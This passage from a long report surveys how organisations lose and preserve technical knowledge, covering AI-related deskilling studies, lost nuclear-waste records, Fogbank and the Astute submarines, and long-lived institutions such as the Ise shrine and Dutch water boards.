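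Studies of other workplaces suggest that how fast an organisation loses knowledge depends on where that knowledge is held. Bongers reviews a study of ambulance companies, which found that both staff turnover and the decay of individual skills mattered. In a car factory, by contrast, workers helped generate most of what the plant learned but did not retain it themselves. Lafond and colleagues note that learning on one shift passed to another. A firm can build what its workers discover into its equipment and procedures, so that the knowledge remains when they leave. *The Infinite Alphabet*, a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, makes a similar point, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post about it. Knowledge fades faster in people than in technology, but technology cannot respond to a problem that its designers never met.

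### What pilots keep and what they lose

According to *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989), people may forget almost nothing of continuous-control tasks, such as riding a bicycle, but a good deal of procedures, such as operating a computer. Bailey paid 35 volunteers to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then brought them back up to 114 days later. Among the 31 who produced usable results, forgetting depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, but not on how quickly they had learned. Because the volunteers had only hours of practice, the experiment is better evidence about what makes people forget than about how fast experienced professionals would.

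Airline pilots provide a more realistic test, because autopilots and flight computers have done much of their work for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still mostly scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

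This broadly matches Bailey's distinction and is bad news for oversight, because the hand skills that lasted are the ones an examiner can see most easily, while the weaknesses were in noticing a fault and knowing what to do next. Casner and his co-authors had only 16 pilots and no record of how well each had flown before years of automation, so they could show which skills were weak but could not measure how much anyone had lost, or how quickly.

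The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had predicted such problems three decades earlier, in an essay on industrial plants called *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator's main job becomes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Handling a plant that has just failed takes more skill than running it routinely, because the plant is in an unusual state. Watching gives operators little practice in that skill and few occasions to recall how the plant works, so the knowledge is harder to retrieve when they need it in a hurry. Better automation makes this worse because operators step in less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

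Her essay also warns that later generations of operators cannot be expected to have the skills of the first. The people who supervised the automated plants of her day could step in because they had often run the same processes by hand. An automated system can therefore appear well supervised for as long as its first supervisors stay in their jobs. Bainbridge was reasoning about how people learn and did not measure any of this. Casner's study of pilots supports her argument about practice, but it cannot test her argument about successors because pilots learn to fly by hand before they fly airliners.

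### Experienced workers and AI

Bainbridge's operators illustrate two problems. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work on which the person would have learned it. Someone who has lost a skill may need only a refresher and remembers having been able to do the job, while someone who never had it may not know what is missing. Both problems can produce the same poor test score, so a researcher has to know what people could do earlier to tell which problem they have.

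The best-known evidence that AI deskills experts comes from a 2025 study in Polish hospitals, described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). The hospitals introduced an AI system that flagged adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, in real time during colonoscopies. It was available only on some days, and the doctors were specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after.

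The comparison is good because it measures what the doctors did unaided, in real patients, with an outcome that matters. But nobody assigned the doctors or the examinations to the two conditions at random. If the patients examined without AI after its introduction had fewer adenomas to find, or if the doctors were busier by then, the rate could have fallen without any loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, told Lenharo that more studies would have to confirm the effect.

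Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may still know how to recognise an adenoma. The study suggests that continuous exposure to AI tools can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without them. A lapse of attention might disappear after a few days without the tool, whereas a lost ability would take retraining. The difference doesn't help the patient on the day of the examination, but it matters a great deal to anyone planning how to keep a skill alive. A study could settle the question by withdrawing the tool and following detection rates over the next few months.

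Such a loss could also build up over a far longer period than the colonoscopy study covered. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team studied accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when the accountants lost the system, the team found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study shows that people can forget how to do parts of a job they do every day. It cannot show how common this is, because it looked at only one group and did not compare them with similar accountants who had kept working by hand.

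### Beginners and AI

Researchers can test beginners more rigorously, because it is easy to assign them at random to learn with or without a tool. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic did this in a 2026 trial with 52 software engineers. All 52 had to complete a basic coding task and could search the web and read instructions. The researchers also prompted half to use an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a later quiz about what they had learned, while the others averaged 67%.

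The AI users did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. They would need that skill to check an AI system's work, and it is close to what Casner's pilots found difficult. Random assignment makes it likely that the assistant caused the gap. But the engineers did a single task and took the quiz soon after, so the trial cannot show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of using the code they had produced.

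A larger experiment in schools separated the effect of AI from the effect of how people use it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes this experiment, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. One group practised as usual, another had a chatbot that gave answers if asked, and a third had an AI tutor designed to make students work through the problem. The students then took an exam without AI.

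| Group | Practice score, compared with ordinary practice | Exam score, compared with ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | no significant difference |

A school that judged the tools by how students did in practice would have considered both very successful. Derex's wheel experiment showed the same gap between performance and understanding. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that people who work this way are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

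The guided tutor avoided the loss, so AI assistance does not have to harm learning. But the tutor's students did no better in the exam than those who had practised in the ordinary way, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. Tsipursky cautions against applying the 17% figure to education in general, because it comes from particular maths problems and one generation of AI.

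Some beginners do keep what they learn with AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. On average they resolved 15% more issues per hour, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. The less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the strongest ones.

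An outage is a convenient test because it removes the tool without anyone choosing which agents lose it. But an outage is short, and the study covered one kind of work in one firm. The result supports Ide's suggestion that AI might pass on to novices some of the tacit knowledge they would otherwise get from a mentor, though it is uncertain how far this extends to harder work. An agent can learn that a certain phrase calms an angry customer without knowing why, and the speed of resolving issues measures performance, much as a student's practice score does. The study did not test whether the agents could handle a kind of complaint that was new to both them and the assistant.

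Tsipursky argues that the results differ because the support agents had to do something with the advice. They could revise a suggested reply, send it, see how the customer reacted and move on to the next case, whereas a student who copied a solution skipped the work that the exercise was for. This is plausible, and it fits the guided tutor too. But it remains a hypothesis, because the studies differ in many other ways, including the age of the learners, the difficulty of the subject and the kind of test. To test it, an experiment would have to give people the same task and the same AI, and vary only what they had to do with its answers.

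AI can also lead people astray without any loss of skill. In an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, those with AI did more and better work on 18 consulting tasks that suited it. On one problem that the researchers had chosen because the AI handled it badly, those with AI reached the right answer less often than those without it. They had followed poor advice that looked like the good advice they had been getting. Accident investigators could easily mistake this for deskilling, but more practice without AI would not necessarily help, since these people already had the knowledge to do better.

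### From months to generations

None of these studies follows a skill through a whole generation. The TriStar data cover 14 years, and the accountants had used their system for more than ten. The colonoscopy study covers only six months, and the programmers' trial covers a single task. The Polish specialists also learned their trade before the AI arrived, so their results cannot show how well a doctor who trained with it would do without it.

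Finding out would mean following trainees until they were teaching trainees of their own, which in medicine takes decades. The AI system in use at the start would be obsolete long before the study ended, so researchers would be measuring the effects of a series of tools. They would also need a comparison group that learned without AI. Hospitals and software firms can still supply one, but once every trainee uses AI from the first day, researchers will be able to compare trainees only with their own teachers.

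## Cases in which technical knowledge was lost and had to be rebuilt

Organisations tend to discover they have lost technical knowledge when they need it again. In the late 1990s Hungary's radioactive waste agency, PURAM, wanted to extend the operating licence of its disposal site at Püspökszilágy, which required a new safety assessment. A contractor surveyed the geology, but the geological authority could not tell from the results whether the ground was good enough. It ordered more work and told PURAM to evaluate the old and new information together. A second contractor did this between 2003 and 2006.

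The NEA (2012) included the site in a collection of cases of memory loss. The second contractor soon found that some of the older data were unusable because no one had recorded enough about their origin for a later reader to judge their quality. Earlier reports drew conclusions without explaining which measurements they used or how these had been processed, so nobody could check the reasoning. The contractor had to repeat some of the sampling, measurements and calculations. PURAM then changed its terms of payment, and it now accepts and pays for a report only after the contractor has uploaded the data behind it, with a description of their origin.

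Good documentation can also become inadequate. In the 1970s, staff at Studsvik in Sweden documented the waste they put into storage to the standards of the time. Those standards have since risen, and the company has to classify all the waste again before final disposal. It now plans to keep every document until the waste is in a repository, because it can't predict what future rules will require.

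### Buried waste and old reactors

At Hanford, the site in Washington state that made plutonium for the first American atomic weapons, workers buried radioactive waste between 1945 and 1975 in a spot that seemed remote. They left it unmarked to avoid attracting attention. Plants grew back over it, and people digging there for another purpose later ran into the waste. The surviving records were inadequate. The NEA concluded in its final report on preservation that hiding a site is a poor way to keep people from disturbing it, because growing communities and industries eventually use land that once seemed remote.

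In 2012 the NEA asked specialists in dismantling nuclear facilities how losses of records, memory and knowledge had affected their work. *The Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2013), the proceedings of a workshop, presents the results. Eleven replies from eight countries gave eleven examples of lost records, nine of lost memory and five of lost knowledge. Often the drawings did not show changes that operators had made to the plant over the years. Some memory was lost when operating staff retired, and the examples of lost knowledge included difficulty in interpreting old documents. None of those who rated the damage said that it had blocked a project. Two reported budget overruns, of 10% and 30%, and three described the effect on costs as trivial or marginal.

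Jean-Guy Nokhamzon of the French Atomic Energy Commission described a worse case at the same workshop. A team dismantling a contaminated facility had no records of its past spills and no reliable inventory of its radioactive sources. The team spent more than 25% of the project's duration reconstructing the minimum information it needed to choose a method. The new surveys also exposed workers to avoidable radiation. The commission had dismantled, or was dismantling, 15 reactors and 11 other facilities, and Nokhamzon reported that every project had lacked accurate records to some degree.

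Neither source gives a typical cost. Nokhamzon chose a striking example, and eleven replies are too few to show how often budgets overrun. Both sources describe the problem as common in facilities built before modern record-keeping rules, and say that it usually makes a project slower and more expensive without stopping it.

### Why people forgot 21 waste sites

The most systematic study in this area deals with ordinary waste. Marcos Buser, a Swiss geologist and waste expert, examined 21 landfills, contaminated sites and dumping practices in Switzerland, Germany and the United States for the NEA's *Loss of information, records, knowledge and memory* (2014). In each case people had forgotten the original disposal or lost important details, which led to pollution and a costly clean-up. Buser listed possible causes and judged which had contributed to each case, using interviews, published accounts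 and his decades of experience with clean-ups. The table shows some of these causes and the number of cases in which he found each.

| Cause | Cases out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Missing records or poor archives | 21 |
| Failure to update records | 21 |
| Too little money | 21 |
| Staff changes | 21 |
| Lack of regulation | 19 |
| General lack of interest | 17 |
| Negligence | 17 |
| Loss or destruction of archives | 10, possibly 13 |
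| War, crisis or bankruptcy | 6 |
| Illegal activity | 4, possibly 10 |
| Misunderstanding of records | 1 |

Several of these causes combined at a lime works in St-Ursanne, in the Swiss Jura. The company had filled old mine galleries above an aquifer with industrial waste, including barrels of heavy oil. It closed in 1993 and sold its premises to a waste firm, which went bankrupt in 1997. When the bankruptcy office cleared out the archive, it asked the cantonal environment agency whether the archive was worth keeping. The agency decided that the technical documents were not valuable enough, and they were sent to be destroyed, although a clean-up was already planned or under way. Engineers later had to reconstruct their contents at great expense.

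Staff changes did similar damage at RUAG, the former armaments company of the Swiss state. For decades the army and its factories had dumped ammunition in lakes, and some of the people who remembered the details still worked there. A pension reform then gave them a choice between retiring at 60 on good terms and working five more years for a smaller pension. They left in large numbers, and within a few years the company had lost most of what NEA calls its "living memory". The officials who designed the reform probably did not know that it would affect the clean-up of lakes.

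Sometimes the information existed but was not used. The city of Winterthur built its Riet landfill over old farm drains, which carried polluted water into a stream or the groundwater. The cantonal land-improvement office had the drainage plans, but for decades the geologists investigating the site did not think to ask for them. At Tössegg, near Zurich, the authorities knew they had buried barrels of acid tar above an important aquifer. Two expert panels recommended a clean-up, but the authorities disagreed and attention to the site lapsed again. Officials who wanted to act could do so only when a local mayor, a farmer about to leave politics, asked the government for a clear statement about the site.

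Buser found only one case in which people had misunderstood the records they had. In Collins's study of lasers, by contrast, detailed documents were not enough. Tacit knowledge matters much less for finding a hazard than for making a complicated device work. Someone cleaning up a landfill mainly needs to know where it is, what is in it and which way the water flows, and can read most of that from a good plan.

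### Decay and neglect

In a 2012 interim report, Buser concluded that technical and environmental factors seemed to have had the least impact of those he examined. The NEA repeated this in its final report, listing the physical degradation of records last among the causes and attributing most losses to weak rules, lack of money, discontinuity and carelessness. If this is right, an organisation with a limited budget should spend it on staff and regular updates before buying more durable paper.

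The evidence for the ranking is weaker than it looks. Buser's final table has no row for decaying paper or failing disks. Its "technical and environmental" group includes poor archives and outdated maps, which he found in all 21 cases, so that group would rank near the top on a simple count. But he argued that people were responsible for these technical losses. At St-Ursanne, for instance, officials failed to recognise the value of an archive that had not decayed. The cases also span only decades, and ordinary paper usually survives that long. Decay could matter far more over several centuries.

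The four causes present in every case are also hard to interpret because Buser did not compare the forgotten sites with well-remembered ones. Staff retire at well-remembered sites too, and many of those sites have tight budgets. Poor handovers and lack of money probably contribute to forgetting, and the individual histories support this, but we cannot tell from the count alone how much difference they make.

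### Fogbank

The best-documented loss of a manufacturing skill occurred in the well-funded American nuclear weapons programme. The programme lost the ability to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, tried to make Fogbank again after a break of more than ten years. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this attempt.

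In 2000 the agency began a programme to refurbish the W76. It had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production experience had retired or left. It had also dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant. The agency recognised from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's greatest risks. It planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider a substitute.

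All three parts of the plan went wrong. The factory opened about a year late because the schedule was unrealistic and the agency and its contractor disagreed over safety rules, a dispute the manager of the warhead programme had no authority to settle. Work at the pilot plant ran out of money after 2003, when the agency moved funds to other warheads, and only partly resumed. The agency also dropped the idea of a substitute, partly because it was confident it could make the original again. Yet the agency had warned in its own review of an earlier refurbishment that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

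In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches of the material. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby and its technicians' skills current. Some accounts give $92 million because they count the substitute twice. The overrun was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that the agency then expected the refurbishment to cost.

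The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains the failure, drawing on a Los Alamos National Laboratory article. The engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records. Their version made a purer material than the original, but the warhead needed an impurity that the old process had happened to leave in. The original makers had never specified or checked for the impurity because they did not know it mattered.

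The people who first made Fogbank did not know that it depended on an impurity, so fuller records or interviews with retired workers might not have helped the new team. Collins found the same kind of gap in the case of the laser, whose builders did not realise that a transformer was essential. Continuous production of Fogbank would have preserved the impurity by accident, at least until someone improved the purification. The failure forced the new team to work out what the material required. The team now controls the impurity deliberately, and in this respect it understands Fogbank better than the original makers did.

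The agency denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the trouble to the normal difficulty of starting a complex process from scratch, though it acknowledged that retirements had made it harder. It also said the new material was at least as good as the old. In a separate commentary, the Center argued that the audit pointed to poor planning and managerial incompetence. Both explanations are compatible with a loss of knowledge. The agency had to relearn the process because it had let the skill lapse, and poor management left too little time to do so.

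### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The sociologists of science Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. They drew on the history of how the weapons spread and on their designers' recollections. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented". A state that wanted them again would have to go through something like reinvention. An article in The Independent about the argument described this as possible, but much harder than people commonly assume.

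A second invention might be easier than the first, because later designers would know that the weapons can work and would have the published physics and better computers. MacKenzie and Spinardi allowed for some of this by calling their claim qualified. The Fogbank case offers support for both sides. The agency had to rediscover part of the process through trial and error, as they would have predicted, but it succeeded within about eight years of deciding to try. It also had historical records, a pilot plant and working weapons laboratories, which a state returning to the subject after several generations might not have.

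Whether a country has lost the ability to make nuclear weapons depends on what counts as losing it. Without new designs and full-scale tests, scientists might lose their grounds for confidence in a weapon long before they lost the ability to build one. That confidence matters a great deal to a military that relies on its warheads and to anyone responsible for their safety, but a state satisfied with a crude weapon might need much less of it.

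In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a weapons programme as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means taking the whole system apart. The erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of this. By the same reasoning, preserving a technology requires keeping its factories, suppliers and institutions as well as its experts. Fogbank's makers, for example, had lost their colleagues and most of their factory.

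### Stockpile stewardship

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. In the defence act for fiscal year 1994, Congress required the Department of Energy to create the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which would preserve expertise and maintain the existing warheads by scientific methods without testing. In 1996 the department added a programme to refurbish the warheads and extend their lives by 20 to 30 years.

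According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the nuclear weapons laboratories could continue underground experiments with plutonium that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and they acquired some of the world's most powerful supercomputers to simulate tests. These tools helped them understand the physics better and recruit and train a new generation of weapons scientists. Senior managers at the two design laboratories said in interviews that the reliability of the stockpile ultimately rests on the judgement of these scientists.

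The programme is therefore a large, practical answer to the argument for uninvention. It gives young scientists difficult problems to work on while older colleagues can still assess their answers. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works, because no one can compare a new scientist's prediction with a full-scale test. Bainbridge's warning about operators applies here too, since the first people to rely on the simulations had trained when such tests could still prove them wrong, while their successors have trained without them.

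Fogbank also showed that a programme can preserve one kind of skill while losing another. The government decided to close the production facility in the early 1990s, before it planned to refurbish the W76. The designers stayed in practice by using computers and experiments, but the people who had made Fogbank no longer had a plant to work in. The $24 million spent on the idle assembly plant roughly indicates the annual cost of keeping a skilled production workforce ready. This was slightly more than the $22 million needed to fix Fogbank production, so keeping every such plant on standby would be expensive.

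Good records are a cheaper way to preserve technical knowledge. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in the American stockpile between 1952 and 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of the plant's data, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and drawings in a vault in Denver. An archive like this would have spared the Fogbank team some work, but they would still have had to search for a property that nobody had noticed. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted a recent issue of its magazine to the subject, covering its research library, its training courses and the rules that keep weapons knowledge secret.

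### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain lost skills in designing and building submarines while it still operated them. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness launched the last of its four Vanguard-class boats in 1998, several years after most of the design work had ended. By the time detailed work on the next class, Astute, was under way, many experienced designers and builders had left. The shipyard was also adopting computer-aided design, which it had never used for a whole submarine. The project fell behind, and in 2003 engineers from the American submarine builder Electric Boat came in to help with design and construction management. The first Astute entered service in 2010, about five years later than planned.

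As with Fogbank, the loss of skills was only one cause of the delay. New software and an over-optimistic contract also contributed. But the British could borrow people from an ally that had kept designing submarines when Britain had not, whereas the Fogbank team had no outside experts to consult because no other organisation had been making the material. A country that shares a technology with an ally has a second group of people who maintain the knowledge, provided that the ally does not stop at the same time and is willing to help.

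### What the losses had in common

| Case | What was missing | How people noticed | What recovery took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Püspökszilágy | The origin and processing of old data | A licence extension required new evidence | A new investigation from 2003 to 2006 |
| Hanford burial ground | Adequate records of the waste | Workers dug into it | Locating and cleaning up the waste |
| French nuclear facility | Records of spills and radioactive sources | Engineers began to plan its dismantling | Over 25% of the project's duration |
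| Fogbank | Production skills, most of the plant and many records | Planners foresaw a problem, then batches failed | $69 million and a year's delay |
| Astute | Skills in design and construction | The project fell behind | Help from American engineers, within a delay of about five years |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the delay to Astute had several causes, while the French figure covers only the time spent recovering information. But in most of these cases, people discovered the loss when they tried to use the knowledge, and by then a project already depended on it. Only the Fogbank planners saw the problem years ahead, and they underestimated it because they took past success as proof that the work could still be done.

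The cases also differ in whether the missing knowledge could be recovered from the object itself. Hungarian geologists could drill and measure again because the rock was still there, and the French team could survey the contaminated rooms. The work was slow and expensive, but both teams knew how to do it. The Fogbank team had to learn from failed batches what it did not know, so it could not estimate how long the work would take. Records of a site's history therefore mainly save time, whereas continued practice may be the only protection for a skill that nobody fully understands. The breaks in production were also much longer than the slack periods economists have used to estimate how fast factories lose know-how.

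### Missing successes and undiscovered losses

Lists of losses cannot show how common loss is. Buser chose 21 sites where people had forgotten something, from a very large number of candidates. Switzerland alone has about 50,000 known polluted sites, and Germany was investigating more than 300,000. If most of them had adequate records, the 21 cases would be rare failures. Auditors investigated Fogbank because the programme was late and over budget, and they had no reason to report on every material the agency remade without trouble.

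The canton of Zurich has had some success in preserving knowledge of its contaminated sites, though it took repeated effort. The canton started a register in 1960 and paid for three more registration projects over the next fifty years. In the NEA collection, C. Sieber credits this work with preventing the sites from being forgotten, but adds that the older records are fading. In 2002, builders in Glattbrugg expected to find traces of a petrol station and an oil spill, but dug up carcinogenic coal tar from a factory that had closed in 1963. Someone had probably registered it in the wrong place, and nobody would have discovered the error if the land had stayed undisturbed.

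Other losses go uncounted because no one has discovered them yet. Swedish farmers used to bury cattle killed by anthrax near where the animals died. The old archives contain no list of the graves, so a forgotten grave goes unnoticed until someone digs there. The spores can survive in soil for a very long time. After an outbreak in 2008, the National Veterinary Institute found that cases had occurred in every county during the twentieth century, and in 2010 it began to search archives for the affected farms. Another outbreak followed in 2011.

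People also conceal losses. Officials and company staff were guarded with Buser because they worried that what they told him could lead to inquiries, and in six of the 21 cases he could not establish whether illegal activity had contributed. Undiscovered and concealed losses make loss look rarer than it is. Leaving out successes has the opposite effect. Researchers could correct for the missing successes by picking sites at random from a national register and checking whether the people now responsible can find and understand the records, but they would still miss sites that were never registered.

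## Institutions and practices that have kept skills alive for centuries

Half of the companies listed on North American stock exchanges disappear within about ten years. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) calculated this in *The mortality of companies* from records of more than 25,000 firms between 1950 and 2009. Old and young firms were equally likely to disappear in a given year, at a rate of roughly 6.7%. At that rate, about one firm in a thousand would last a century, and about one in a billion would last three centuries.

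An institution that has to keep a skill alive for three centuries should expect to outlive the government that set it up. Chinese dynasties of the past two thousand years lasted about 300 years at most, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The same article describes *The vulnerability of aging states*, in which the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues examined the lifespans of 324 pre-modern states over five millennia. They found that a state's risk of ending rose for its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed a few to persist for millennia. The rise is uncertain, since an earlier study of 42 empires, mentioned by Resilience, found that age made no difference to the risk.

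These figures measure how long organisations last, which is only loosely related to how long their knowledge lasts. Iyengar (2015) points out in *this is how long your business will last according to science* that the companies counted as dead include those that merged or were acquired, after which the same people may go on doing the same work. Organisations can also lose knowledge without closing, as the American nuclear weapons programme did when its staff no longer knew how to make Fogbank.

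### The arithmetic of survival

If an organisation has the same risk of failure r every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − r)^n. For a 90% chance of lasting 300 years, r has to be

1 − 0.9^(1/300) ≈ 0.035%

or about one chance in 2,850 each year. That is around 190 times lower than the rate for listed companies. It is also too low for anyone to check by observation, because an inspector who watched 28 such organisations for a century would expect to see only one of them fail.

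Several weaker institutions can preserve knowledge more reliably than a single strong one. Suppose five independent institutions hold the same knowledge and each has a 1% risk of failure every year. Each has a 37% chance of lasting a century, so the chance that all five fail in that time is 0.63^5, or about 10%. If the survivors train replacements for the failed institutions every 25 years, the knowledge disappears only when all five fail within the same 25-year period. The chance of that is about 0.05% per period, so the knowledge has a 99.8% chance of surviving the century. The semiotician Thomas Sebeok relied on this kind of renewal when he proposed a relay of generations to pass on warnings about nuclear waste.

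| Arrangement | Chance that the knowledge lasts 100 years | Chance that it lasts 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 37% | 5% |
| Five custodians, never replaced | 90% | 22% |
| Five custodians, with failed ones replaced every 25 years | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| The same, plus a 0.1% yearly risk of an event that destroys all five | 90% | 74% |

The last row no longer assumes that the custodians fail independently. Five archives in one country can burn in the same war, five laboratories can lose the same grant, and five training schools can all decide in the same decade that a machine has made their subject obsolete. One such event every thousand years, on average, cancels most of the benefit of renewal, and adding more custodians of the same sort does not help. Planners would do better to choose custodians that differ in where they are, who pays them and why they want the knowledge.

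Renewal also depends on someone noticing that a custodian has failed. That is easy when an organisation closes, but much harder when it loses the skill while keeping its name and budget. Long-lived institutions have dealt with this in different ways, some far more reliable than others.

### The shrine at Ise

The Ise shrine in Japan, the most important in Shinto, consists mainly of wooden buildings with thatched roofs. About every twenty years, carpenters build new ones to the same design on an empty plot beside the old ones, and craftspeople remake more than 1,500 garments, swords and other treasures. The custom began in 690. The 62nd rebuilding took place in 2013, and preparations for the next, due in 2033, have started.

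The interval between rebuildings is short enough that a carpenter can help as an apprentice in his twenties, take charge in his forties and advise in his sixties, so each generation learns from people who have done the job. Collins found the same chain of practitioners among laser builders. The carpenters also get good feedback, because the old building is still standing when the new one goes up and anyone can compare the two.

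The regular rebuilding at Ise broke down during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the taxes that had paid for it stopped coming in. Nobody fully rebuilt the inner shrine between 1462 and 1585. Six rebuildings should have taken place in that time, and no one who had worked on the shrine in 1462 was alive to work on it in 1585. The outer shrine had a similar gap, which ended in 1563 after a Buddhist nun called Seijun had collected donations. The carpenters who resumed the work had written descriptions and had made other wooden buildings in the meantime. Practice at Ise cannot explain how the skill survived those 123 years, so it probably survived because carpenters had other customers.

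Money for rebuilding the Ise shrine has come in turn from the court, warlords, the shogun's government, the modern state and, since the Second World War, private donors. The rebuilding due in 1949 took place in 1953. The 2013 rebuilding cost more than 50 billion yen. Although this rehearsal serves no technical purpose, donors pay for it because the ceremony matters to them.

Ise preserves its carpenters' ability to produce the same building from the same kind of timber. They can do this without knowing which features of the design are necessary, much as the participants in Derex's experiment built fast wheels without being able to explain why they were fast. If suitable cypress ran out, the carpenters would need to know why the old methods worked.

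### Dutch water boards

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and local water boards have managed its dikes and drainage since the thirteenth century. Each landowner originally had to maintain a stretch of dike. Officials inspected it and fined anyone who had neglected it. The boards later replaced this labour with taxes and hired their own staff. They still set and collect their own taxes from the residents the dikes protect, who elect most of the councillors.

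The number of water boards fell from about 2,600 in 1950 to 21 today as boards merged, and the pumps kept running. More than 99% of the boards would count as dead under the method Daepp and colleagues used for companies.

Of all these cases, the water boards come closest to preserving real understanding, because their staff have to adapt as the land sinks and the sea rises. A continuing need preserves the ability to do a job with whatever technique works best at the time, so the boards have given up some old skills and kept others. When steam engines replaced windmills, the boards no longer needed millers, and volunteers now keep that craft going.

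The need also provides constant feedback, since fields flood if the pumps stop. But routine work does not test a dike against a storm that comes once in several generations. In February 1953 the sea broke through in the south-west and killed 1,836 people. Engineers at the national water agency had already warned that many dikes were too low, but the people who controlled the money had not acted on their expertise. Afterwards the government stopped using the highest remembered flood as its guide and set standards by probability, with sea defences in Holland designed for a storm expected once in 10,000 years. Dikes still fail in unfamiliar ways. In 2003 a peat dike at Wilnis gave way during a drought because the dried peat had become too light to hold back the water. Boards now also inspect such dikes in dry weather.

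### Universities and monasteries

The American university president Clark Kerr counted about 85 Western institutions founded by 1520 that still existed in recognisable form, and 70 of them were universities. Universities have drawn income from fees, endowments, churches and states, and this variety helped many of them outlast their founders. They also train their own staff, by teaching and examining students and appointing some of them to teach and examine the next generation.

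Examinations regularly check whether students have learned what their teachers know, but they are poor at catching the teachers' own mistakes. For centuries medical faculties tested students on the anatomy of the ancient physician Galen, who had relied partly on dissecting animals, and students who repeated his mistakes passed. Andreas Vesalius exposed many of those mistakes in 1543 by dissecting human bodies. The practice of teaching is what universities have preserved best. They have lasted partly because they could replace Galen's anatomy with Vesalius's, so their age is weak evidence that they can keep any particular body of knowledge.

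Even religious orders that tried to keep their practices unchanged lost some of them. Benedictine monks sang Gregorian chant for many centuries, and the earliest written notation only reminded singers of melodies they already knew. The old way of singing gradually faded, and in the nineteenth century the monks of Solesmes in France had to reconstruct the melodies by comparing medieval manuscripts. They largely succeeded, but scholars still disagree about the rhythm, which the first singers had learned by ear.

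### Rewriting the longest proof in mathematics

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry, comparable to the periodic table in chemistry. According to Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes*, the proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by over 100 mathematicians. By 2015 perhaps four living people understood it, all aged between 66 and 71. One of them, Stephen Smith, said they could die, retire or forget.

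Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned the proof classifying the finite simple groups, declared it finished in 1981 and then set out to rewrite it with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Solomon explains in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2018) that some of the original articles cited articles that were never published. The new version would present the whole argument in one series of books, 3,000 to 4,000 pages long, and rely on a short, stated list of earlier results. The original proof also turned out to have a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages.

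The first volume of Gorenstein, Lyons and colleagues' *The classification of the finite simple groups* came out in 1994, two years after Gorenstein died. Five more followed by 2005, but the seventh did not appear until 2018. Solomon hoped then to complete all twelve by 2023, but by that year the series had reached its tenth volume. The mathematicians' universities paid their salaries and the American Mathematical Society published the books, but the project also relied on people who kept working after retiring.

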